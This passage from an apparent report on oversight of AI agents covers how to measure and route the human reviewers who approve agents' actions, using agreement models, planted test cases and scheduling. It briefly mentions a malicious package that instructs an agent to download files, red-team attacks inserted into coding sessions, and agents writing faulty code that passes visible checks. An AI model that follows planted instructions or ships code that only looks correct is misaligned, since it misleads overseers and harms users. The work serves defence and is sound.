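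*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on breast and skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and general-knowledge questions, all involving decisions between two options. In each task, people whose decisions were more similar to their peers' also tended to be more accurate. This evidence is useful because real people made the judgements and the researchers could check them against known outcomes.

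The result applies poorly to gates where danger is rare. Suppose a colleague who approves every database change without reading it joins the invented company's database and security engineers. If 5% of changes are dangerous, this colleague agrees with the two engineers on about 92% of changes on average, compared with 91% for the security engineer and 90% for the database engineer. The database engineer is the best reviewer but has the lowest average, because every correct rejection that the others miss counts as a disagreement.

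The Dawid-Skene model estimates each reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate separately, so it can distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who approves everything. It would still need three reviewers besides the one who approves everything, because someone who always gives the same answer provides no information about the actions.

Walter and Irwig point out that the reviewer who agrees least with the majority may simply be applying different criteria. They also warn that kappa, a common measure of agreement adjusted for chance, falls when a condition is very rare or very common, even if everyone's error rates stay the same. So a company shouldn't compare one reviewer's kappa on payments with another's on database changes if dangerous actions are much more common in one than the other.

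### Reviewers who copy each other

Suppose two reviewers are each right 65% of the time, but one simply copies the other. A third reviewer works independently and is right 90% of the time. The copiers agree on every action, and the expert agrees with each of them on 62%. The products of the edges come out as 1, 0.24 and 0.24, so the expert's estimated edge is

√(0.24 × 0.24 ÷ 1) = 0.24

This corresponds to an accuracy of 62%. The same calculation gives each copier an accuracy of 100%. A router using these estimates would send risky actions to the people least able to judge them rather than to the expert.

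Less extreme copying also distorts the estimates. If the two weaker reviewers agreed on 80% of actions, rather than the 54.5% expected if they worked independently, they would appear to be 89% accurate and the expert 65%.

The chest X-ray readings may be a real example of correlated errors. The model estimated that reader 2 had the lowest catch rate and the most false alarms. Walter and Irwig note that reader 2 may have been less accurate or used a different diagnostic strategy, but that the figures are also consistent with correlated errors by readers 1 and 3. With only three readers, estimating the model's unknowns uses all the information in the data, leaving none to distinguish these explanations.

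A fourth reviewer helps because the model will then fit badly if two reviewers agree more than it predicts. The bad fit would show the company that something was wrong, though not necessarily which pair to believe. Two reviewers who learned the job from the same manual may have picked up the same correct judgments or the same mistakes.

Reviewers who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, since they may all believe the agent's explanation. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) studies a similar problem on the social network X, where users rate whether short notes added to misleading posts are helpful. A partisan user can agree with the consensus for reasons unrelated to a note's quality, and models like Dawid-Skene treat that agreement as reliability.

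Their method describes each rating as a sum of several parts:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity to quality × note's quality) + (rater's ideology × note's ideology) + noise

The fourth term absorbs agreement that comes from shared ideology, and the third gives more influence to people whose remaining judgements follow quality. Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's existing type of model to reach the same accuracy. Nobody knows the true quality of those notes, so the test relied on internal consistency. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the truth, the method separated good raters from bad ones well.

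At a company, the shared influence might be a department's willingness to take risks or its trust in a particular agent. Three or four reviewers are far too few to estimate such an influence from their answers. It is more practical to have them judge separately, before they see the agent's reasoning or each other's decisions, which prevents some of the shared error. A second approval is also worth less when both approvers miss the same dangers, as the section on how risky actions reach the wrong reviewer discusses.

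### Hard actions and narrow specialists

Some actions are harder to judge than others, which by itself makes errors cluster. If everyone fails on the same obscure commands, their errors are correlated even though nobody copied anyone. GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties), which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, therefore gives each case its own difficulty as well as giving each reviewer an ability. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, write its central formula as

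chance that the reviewer is right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the reviewer's ability and a larger *β* means an easier case. Three cases show how the formula behaves:

| | Ability 2 | Ability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy action (*β* = 3) | 99.8% | 82% |
| Ordinary action (*β* = 1) | 88% | 62% |
| Hard action (*β* = 0.2) | 60% | 52% |

In this table, a reviewer's ability matters most on ordinary actions. On very hard ones, everyone's accuracy approaches chance. Allowing for difficulty can therefore keep a specialist from seeming to get worse when a router sends them the hardest actions.

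GLAD's formula never gives a reviewer less than a 50% chance of being right, as long as ability and ease are both positive. This is a problem at an approval gate because some dangerous actions look safe to almost everyone, such as deleting a column that only one monthly report uses. Most reviewers would be wrong about that deletion, and the model would tend to count their agreement as evidence that it was easy to judge and safe.

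A single ability score also can't describe a reviewer who is good at one kind of work and bad at another. It would rank the invented company's finance officer last, even though they catch three times as many dangerous payments as the security engineer.

*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) estimates each person's reliability separately for each case. One part of the model predicts the right answer from the text, and another predicts whether a given person will be reliable on that text. In the model, a reliable person gives the right answer and an unreliable one picks an answer at random. EM or a similar procedure trains both parts, so that each improves the other.

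To test the method, they simulated a team for each of two text-sorting tasks. Each team had a narrow expert for every category, who was always right in that category and knew the answer 65% of the time in the others. It also had a broad expert who made mistakes 5% of the time, someone who answered at random, and someone who deliberately gave wrong answers 80% of the time. They also used real answers from 164 crowd workers, who judged whether one sentence followed from another. The method predicted the right answers and identified the least reliable people better than earlier methods did.

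The model has many more unknowns than Dawid-Skene and is hard to train from scratch, so Li and colleagues first train it on answers from a simpler method, such as a majority vote. If most reviewers share a misconception, the model learns that misconception first. A company with three reviewers would do better to estimate a separate confusion matrix for each broad kind of action. This requires enough shared cases of each kind, but the company can see exactly which cases each estimate is based on.

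### Too few cases to learn from

Dividing the data in this way shrinks samples that are already small. EM works poorly on small samples because it finds only the best-fitting values. Pullin and colleagues note that it often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the original anaesthetist data. If a gate used an estimate that a reviewer never misses a danger, that reviewer's approval would reduce the estimated chance of danger to zero, and the gate could not overrule it even if every other reviewer disagreed.

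A Bayesian version avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about each reviewer's accuracy. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software calculates its estimates roughly as if each reviewer had already judged eight cases for each possible true answer and got 60% of them right. If the true answers were known, a reviewer who had rejected all five of the dangerous actions they saw would get an estimated catch rate of (5 + 4.8) ÷ (5 + 8), or about 75%, instead of 100%. The eight imaginary cases matter less as evidence accumulates.

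The software can also fit a hierarchical model, which assumes that reviewers are somewhat alike and pulls each person's estimate towards the group's. The fewer reviews a person has done, the more their estimate moves. Pullin and colleagues cite simulations and examples by Paun and colleagues in which this generally improved predictions. At the invented company, however, the model could overestimate the finance officer's catch rate for database changes by pulling it towards the engineers'.

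*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared ways of combining five language models' scores for news summaries by how well the results matched human ratings. On 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene model had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average of the scores. On samples of 50 summaries, it lost almost all of this advantage, with a correlation of 0.529 compared with 0.526 for the average.

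The cause is the size of the confusion matrix. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 25 cells, and 50 summaries leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn's own method uses five parameters per judge, one for how closely the judge's scores follow quality and four for how the judge uses the scale. It reached 0.550 on the samples of 50.

At an approval gate with two answers, each reviewer's matrix has only two rates to estimate. But when dangerous actions are rare, there is still too little data to estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If 5% of the actions at a gate are dangerous, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three dangerous ones, which is too few to determine, with any model, whether a reviewer catches 80% of them or 45%.

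### Adding a model of the actions

The methods above don't use the content of the actions. The Dawid-Skene model takes as input only who gave which answer, so it can't use the fact that a new command closely resembles twenty that everyone rejected. CROWDLAB, which Goh and colleagues developed at the data-quality company Cleanlab, adds a classifier that predicts the answer from the case itself. At an approval gate, the automated check could serve as this classifier if it outputs a probability.

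For each case, CROWDLAB takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the reviewers' answers. It treats each answer as a probability too, based on how often a typical reviewer agrees with the consensus. Suppose that figure is 90%, the check gives an action a 70% chance of danger, and the one person who reviewed it says it is safe. If the check's weight is 0.6 and the reviewer's is 0.8, the combined chance of danger is

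(0.6 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10) ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = 36%

The method can therefore score an action that only one person has reviewed, and it doesn't need repeated rounds of calculation. On real image datasets with several annotators, it estimated the correct labels, their quality and the annotators' quality better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD did.

The weights still come from cases that several people have judged. A reviewer's weight depends on how often they agree with others on shared cases, compared with how often the most common answer would be right:

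weight = 1 − (1 − reviewer's agreement with others) ÷ (1 − accuracy of always giving the most common answer)

This formula suits datasets with several reasonably common answers. If 95% of the shared actions are safe, a reviewer who agrees with colleagues 90% of the time gets a weight of 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or −1, which would count their judgement against the answer they chose. If half the shared actions were dangerous, the same agreement rate would give a weight of 0.8. A company would have to balance safe and dangerous actions in its shared sample or change the formula before using CROWDLAB at a gate.

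The classifier can also repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Goh and colleagues trained theirs on majority votes, so a danger that most reviewers miss is labeled safe in its training data. If reviewers see the automated check's result before they decide, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

### Disagreement without a right answer

All of these methods assume that one answer is correct and that disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested the Dawid-Skene model on data from DICES, where that assumption is doubtful. DICES is a pair of datasets in which many people rated conversations with chatbots as safe or unsafe. The raters disagreed, as people reasonably can about what is unsafe. In the smaller dataset, DICES-350, each conversation had 104 to 123 ratings.

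Despite this disagreement, the model assigned more than 99% probability to its answer for 98% of the conversations in DICES-350 and 92% in the larger dataset, DICES-990. It treated the many dissenting votes as rater errors, and estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, little better than chance, and an unsafe one 78–83% of the time. Kohli writes that the model "interprets legitimate disagreement on the minority class as annotator incompetence".

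The model is this confident because it treats the raters' votes as independent. Suppose raters call an unsafe conversation unsafe 80% of the time and a safe one unsafe 45% of the time. If 100 of them split 70 to 30 in favour of "unsafe", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the model puts the odds that the conversation is unsafe at about 20,000 to 1. Each vote shifts the odds only slightly, but the model multiplies all 100 shifts together as though each vote were new evidence about a single fact.

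Kohli also checked whether the model could tell divisive conversations from clear ones. With ten ratings for each conversation in DICES-350, simple vote shares had a correlation of 0.63 with how divided the full group was, compared with 0.23 for the model's probabilities. The model did worse than vote shares on both datasets, even though DICES-350 had ratings for nearly every combination of person and conversation.

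The comparison favours vote shares because it used the full group's vote shares as the standard. Someone who believes that each conversation really is safe or unsafe could argue that the model worked as intended, as Kohli acknowledges. Kohli tested only the original version of the model and only questions with two answers. The experiment shows that the model discards disagreement, but it can't show that the people who disagreed were right.

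Whether an agent's command will delete the only copy of a table has a right answer, but whether the agent should delete a year of old logs is partly a matter of policy. If a security engineer rejects such log deletions and two other reviewers approve them, a model that estimates reliability from agreement would estimate a high false-rejection rate for the security engineer. Before trusting that rate, someone should find out whether the reviewers disagree about what the command does or about whether the company should allow it.

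### When each action goes to one person

These methods compare different reviewers' answers on the same action, but an efficient router sends each action to only one reviewer. If 5% of database changes are dangerous, the database engineer will reject 8.75% of them. The security engineer, who catches far fewer of the dangerous changes, would reject the same share if about 9.4% of changes were dangerous. With only one answer per action, we therefore can't distinguish a good reviewer who saw few dangerous actions from a weaker reviewer who saw more.

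The reviewers don't all have to judge every action. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that the Dawid-Skene model's unknowns can be recovered from the answers of pairs of reviewers. Pairs also need fewer shared cases than groups of three to give reliable estimates. Each reviewer must share cases with several others, and for each possible answer, one of those others must rarely give it when it is wrong. A company can't know in advance which reviewers those are, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning work so that every pair of reviewers shares some cases.

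At a gate, the company could pick a random sample of actions and ask the other reviewers to judge them too. The agent wouldn't have to wait for them, because the assigned reviewer's decision would take effect as usual and the others could answer later, without seeing it. If the company has 10,000 database changes a year and sends 2% of them to all three employees, it needs 400 extra reviews, or about 33 hours at five minutes each. But the sample would contain only about ten dangerous changes. Even if someone established the right answers, a catch rate of 80% measured on ten changes would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

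Sampling more heavily from risky changes, such as those that delete or overwrite data, would supply a larger number of dangerous examples for the same effort. The model estimates the share of dangerous actions in the sample, so that share doesn't have to match the share in ordinary work. The resulting catch rates would apply to risky changes, which the company most needs to route well.

Whether an action gets a second reviewer must not depend on the first reviewer's answer. If a company asks for a second opinion only after a rejection, as many naturally would, it will learn how often the first reviewer raises false alarms but miss the dangerous actions they wrongly approved. The shared sample therefore has to include approved actions, even though most will turn out to be safe. If reviewing them takes too much time, the company can plant test cases that it already knows are dangerous.

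## Measuring reviewers with planted test cases

A planted test case is an action with a known right answer, which a company slips into a reviewer's ordinary work. If the company plants 20 dangerous database changes and the database engineer rejects 16 of them, the engineer's measured catch rate is 80%. Because the right answers are known in advance, the company doesn't have to infer them from agreement among reviewers.

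The idea is much older than AI agents. Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about people watching radar screens and inspecting factory goods. Many airports now use threat image projection software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Companies that pay online workers to label data hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, a practice that *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes as common.

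Planted cases are most useful for measuring the catch rate, because nobody has a reason to recheck a dangerous action that a reviewer approved until something breaks. A company can estimate the false-rejection rate from ordinary work by having a colleague check each rejected action, then dividing the number of needless rejections by the number of actions reviewed, nearly all of which are safe.

### What a valid test case needs

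Reviewers must see a planted case on the same screen, and with the same history, as a real action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user has told it to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, so a reviewer who saw only the last request could not recognise the danger.

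The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The action's exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% |
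| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% |

A catch rate measures how well a reviewer does with a particular screen. A company that tests people with a detailed questionnaire, then asks them to approve real actions from a one-line prompt, will probably overestimate how much they catch.

The planted cases also have to cover each kind of action and a range of difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the fault 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another. A company that planted only the easier kind of fault would overestimate how often each reviewer catches faults.

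Finally, approving a planted case must do no harm. The gate can mark the case in a record the reviewer doesn't see, and discard the action whatever the reviewer decides. The command should also name a database that doesn't exist or a disposable copy, in case a fault in the gate lets it through. If the company creates a case by changing the text of a real request, the original request still needs its own review afterwards.

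### Twenty cases or four hundred days

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted cases has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. At the invented company, where 5% of database changes are dangerous, a reviewer has to catch at least 70% of the dangerous ones to be worth consulting instead of the automated check, so 20 cases are too few to show that this reviewer qualifies. With the same catch rate over 80 cases, the interval would run from about 70% to 87%, just enough to support consulting the reviewer.

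Twenty cases are enough to reveal a large difference between two reviewers. If the security engineer caught nine of 20, the database engineer, who caught 16, would lead by 35 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 63.

Planting one test case a day would supply 20 in a month of work. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer judges 50 actions a day, 20 natural cases would take about 400 working days to arrive. By then the reviewer's skill and the agents may both have changed, and someone would still have to find the dangerous actions that the reviewer missed.

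*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A reviewer who judges 12,500 actions a year would get about 112 planted cases, fewer than one in 100. That is a reasonable number for one kind of action, but it leaves few cases for each kind if the company divides them among several.

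Airports show how many cases it takes to compare people whose abilities are similar. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. On average, a screener had to see 125 fake threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, matched how reliability grew with the number of cases:

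new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is the new test's length divided by the original's. Cutting a test from 125 cases to 20 makes *k* 0.16 and lowers reliability from 0.7 to about 0.27. Nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores would then be due to chance.

The invented company's three reviewers differ much more, with catch rates of 80%, 45% and 10% on database changes. Testing each of them on 20 cases would give a reliability of about 0.9. A short test can therefore distinguish a specialist from someone outside their field, but a company choosing between two database engineers needs a long one.

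A company should be especially careful before removing someone from their role because of a low score. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) argues for calculating a confidence interval before dismissing a worker, because the worker may have been unlucky on a few tasks.

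### Pooling similar reviewers and actions

Pooling narrows an estimate by using other people's results as well as the reviewer's own. Suppose the company has tested many database engineers, who catch 75% of planted dangers on average and differ only moderately from one another. It might count that record as equal to 30 extra cases:

pooled catch rate = (16 + 30 × 0.75) ÷ (20 + 30) = 77%

The 95% interval narrows from 34 points wide to 22, and now runs from about 65% to 87%, with no additional test cases for this engineer.

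The weight given to the group's record, 30 here, should be larger the more alike the reviewers really are. The screeners that Buser and colleagues studied were so similar that their average should count as much as about 54 cases. For a group with wide differences, a weight of two or three might be right.

Pooling assumes that the reviewer is typical of the group. If the company pooled the security engineer, who caught nine of 20 planted cases, with the database engineers, the security engineer's estimated catch rate would be (9 + 22.5) ÷ 50, or 63%. That is slightly above the automated check's 60%, although the security engineer's true catch rate is 45%. The company should therefore group reviewers by their work and training, which it knows before it sees any scores.

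A company can also pool results across kinds of action, for example by using results on deleted tables to help estimate how well a reviewer judges deleted columns. This assumes that a reviewer who is good at one is usually good at the other. Pooling payments with database changes would give badly wrong estimates for the finance officer, who judges payments well and database changes poorly.

Test cases also differ in difficulty, so a reviewer who happens to get harder ones will look worse. Hossain and colleagues handled this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates one adjustment for each participant and one for each scenario, and pulls both towards the average. Even with this model, 120 unsafe decisions per screen were too few to tell whether organising the evidence helped. The adjusted difference between the last two screens favoured the organised version by 7.9 percentage points, but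 the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

When pooling isn't justified, a company can still account for uncertainty by penalising reviewers whose reliability estimates are noisy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found such a penalty important in simulations of 31 workers tested on ten questions each. A gate could rank a reviewer who caught 75 of 100 planted dangers above one who caught four of five, because the second estimate is less certain.

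### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest test of this kind at an approval gate compared human reviewers with a commercial product. In August 2026, Anthropic reported results from 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

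The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands the check missed were also unusually hard for people to catch.

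Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, and the section on sharing out limited reviewing time covers models of both. The decline was gentler in a study of airport screeners cited by CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre. Their detection of fake threats fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then declined faster as the shift went on.

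Similarly, Anthropic's usage data show that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of prompts if fewer than 3% were dangerous, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they dislike its design. Still, the difference suggests that users engage more with a plan than with a single command, which would be a reason to have them make some decisions at the planning stage.

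The testers' average catch rate is precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, but each person faced only one dangerous command, so the same average could come from everyone catching about one in seven, or from a skilled minority catching nearly all of them and the rest catching none. These two cases call for different policies, because a company could route actions to a skilled minority if it knew who they were.

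The setting also limits how well the result applies to a real gate. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and probably knew less about what a command would affect. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The company was testing its own product, and its article doesn't give either side's false-rejection rate, which a fair comparison would need.

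Most importantly, the study did not vary expertise or match commands to specialists, so it does not show how well a database engineer would review dangerous database changes. Dissanayake and colleagues provide limited evidence from a different task. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Expertise seems to have helped, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Confidence was a poor indicator of success, since participants rated their confidence four or five out of five on 79% of the faults they missed.

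The 89% matters for routing even if experts do much better than the testers. If the invented company's check caught 89% of dangerous database changes, a human reviewer replacing it would need to catch 99% to justify the cost of a review, given the losses used earlier. The required rate would be lower if a missed danger caused a larger loss. A company with a strong check should therefore test the check and the specialist on the same planted cases before sending routine changes to the specialist.

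### Why people miss rare dangers

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 45% of unsafe requests with the simplest screen, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks, people and screens differed, and so did the frequency of danger. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas each tester saw one planted danger in a session.

Psychologists have studied this difference mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

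*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more willing to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

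Planted cases can also help reviewers catch real dangers, because reviewers then see dangers more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find letters among similar shapes and added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection of the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% in the ordinary trials. Detection improved even without feedback on the extra trials, though students who got feedback were more accurate overall.

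Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the rare-target effect, probably because it repeatedly confirmed that no target was there. Reviewers at an approval gate should therefore get feedback on how they handled planted dangers, but not confirmation each time they approve a safe action.

Planting test cases changes the catch rate it measures. If one real action in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants one case in every 50 reviews, reviewers see dangerous cases about 20 times as often as they would otherwise. The catch rate measured this way may not hold after the planting stops, so a company that relies on it should keep planting cases at a similar rate.

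Reviewers who are readier to reject also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people looked at each image. In the other, only one person did, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. The researchers did not recommend a clinical trial.

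Whether such a shift is worthwhile at a gate depends on how common dangerous actions are. Given the invented company's losses, if 5% of actions are dangerous, one extra percentage point of catch rate makes up for about 2.6 extra points of false rejections. If 0.1% are dangerous, it makes up for only 0.05 of a point. A company should therefore plant cases mainly among actions it has already sorted as risky.

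### Costs, giveaways and unknown dangers

Planted cases take time that reviewers could spend on real actions. For someone who reviews 50 actions a day, one five-minute planted case a day takes 2% of their reviewing time. A test of 80 cases takes nearly seven hours in total. Frequent planting can also slow decisions on the other cases. In the first experiment by Chen and Howe, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when planted images were common, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. Someone also has to write the cases, and a convincing one may need a realistic history of dozens of agent steps.

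Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images where the threat was added to loose items in a tray and 8% of those where it was added to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on the tests and still miss a real weapon. At an approval gate, reviewers might recognise a test by an unfamiliar server name or a request with no earlier conversation.

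Reusing a small set of test cases makes them easier to recognise. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* warns that workers can jointly identify the test questions and pay attention only to those. Reviewers who share an office could do the same. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its fake threats each year, yet detection still rose towards 90%. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. As scores clustered near the maximum, the number of cases needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

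Imperfect test cases can still rank people usefully. The same airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such attempts with the screeners' scores on fake threats. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners as a group found only 79% of the real items, less than their scores on fake ones implied. Scores on planted cases are therefore safer for choosing between reviewers than for estimating how many dangerous actions they will miss.

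A company can plant only dangers it has thought of, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two letters, and planting only one of them did not make students better at finding the other. So a reviewer trained by frequent fake deletions may get no better at noticing a leak. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on Anthropic's study on his blog, describes a malicious package that tells an agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation, so a collection of obviously destructive commands would not include anything like it.

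New test cases can come from recent incidents, near misses and people hired to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic, which used the other set to strengthen the check. The strengthened check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed. A company could likewise train its reviewers on some cases and reserve others for measurement.

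A company can use Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio to check whether its planted cases resemble real dangers. The ratio also equals the share of the agent's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of separately planted errors the same reviewer misses. If a reviewer missed 20% of the planted errors and a later audit finds that they let through six of the agent's 12 dangerous actions, or 50%, the ratio is 2.5. Twelve cases leave a wide margin of error, but if the ratio stays well above 1, the planted cases are too easy or of the wrong kind. The company can then use the missed actions for its next set of tests.

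## Sharing out limited reviewing time

Sending every action to its best reviewer works only while that reviewer has time. Suppose two dangerous actions, X and Y, are waiting, and each of two reviewers has time for one of them. Their chances of catching the danger are:

| | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Reviewer 1 is better at judging both X and Y. A router that assigns X first gives it to reviewer 1, leaving reviewer 2 for Y, and the two people catch 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 dangers on average. Giving X to reviewer 2 and Y to reviewer 1 raises the average to 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, because reviewer 1's lead is only 0.10 on X but 0.55 on Y.

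### The assignment problem

Matching a batch of jobs to people with limited time is known in operations research as the assignment problem. At an approval gate, the router chooses one decision-maker for each action, either a reviewer or the automated check, to maximise

sum over all actions of *s* × *p* × *c*

Here *s* is the stake, the loss if a danger in the action gets through, *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, and *c* is the catch rate of whoever decides it. Each action must go to exactly one decision-maker. A reviewer's capacity is the number of reviews they can do well in the time available, and no reviewer can be assigned more than that. If reviewers also differ in how many safe actions they reject, the router subtracts the expected loss from those rejections.

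Stakes can change which arrangement is better in the small example. If missing the danger in X causes ten times as much loss as missing the one in Y, giving X to reviewer 1 prevents 9.30 units of loss on average, compared with 8.85 for the other arrangement. The two arrangements are equally good when the loss from X is 5.5 times the loss from Y, because reviewer 1's advantage over reviewer 2 is 0.55 on Y and 0.10 on X.

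The router needs the whole batch before it can solve the problem, so the company must decide how long to collect actions. Collecting them for ten minutes gives the router more combinations to choose from, but it also delays an urgent repair by up to ten minutes.

### What an expert's hour is worth

The shadow price of a reviewer's time is the amount by which total losses would fall if the reviewer had a little more of it. Suppose 30 database changes reach the invented company's gate one morning. The database engineer has an hour, enough for 12 five-minute reviews, and the automated check decides the rest. A missed danger costs 100, and the engineer's catch rate is 20 percentage points higher than the check's, so reviewing a change with a 4% chance of danger saves 100 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.80. The best use of the hour is:

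| Chance of danger | Changes waiting | Saving per review | Changes the engineer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 1% | 12 | 0.20 | 0 |

A thirteenth review would go to another change in the middle row and save 0.40, so the shadow price of a review is 0.40. This value falls as more reviewing time becomes available. An extra hour would cover the remaining six changes in the middle row and six from the bottom row, saving 3.60, or an average of 0.30 per review.

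Earlier calculations used a fixed cost of 0.50 per review. That may be a fair estimate of the other work a review displaces, but it doesn't change with how busy the engineer is. On this morning, a router using it would send the engineer only the eight riskiest changes and leave 20 minutes unused. If 16 changes each had a 4% chance of being dangerous, the same router would send all 16 to the engineer, who has time for only 12. The shadow price would be 0.80 on that busier morning.

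Once each reviewer's time has a price, the router can handle actions separately again. It sends each action to the reviewer with the largest saving minus price. In the first example, a price of 0.30 for reviewer 1 and zero for reviewer 2 produces the right split. Action X goes to reviewer 2, whose net saving is 0.80 against reviewer 1's 0.60, and Y goes to reviewer 1, whose net saving is 0.55 against reviewer 2's 0.30.

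Shadow prices also show where more staff would help most. Suppose all three employees at the invented company have more work in their own fields than they can review, and 5% of each kind of action is dangerous. Because the check is weakest on payments, an extra hour of the finance officer's time would save 27, compared with 12 for the database engineer and 9 for the security engineer.

### Fraud alerts and nine simulated analysts

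Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, brought individual workload limits and unequal error costs into learning to defer. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their method, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent.
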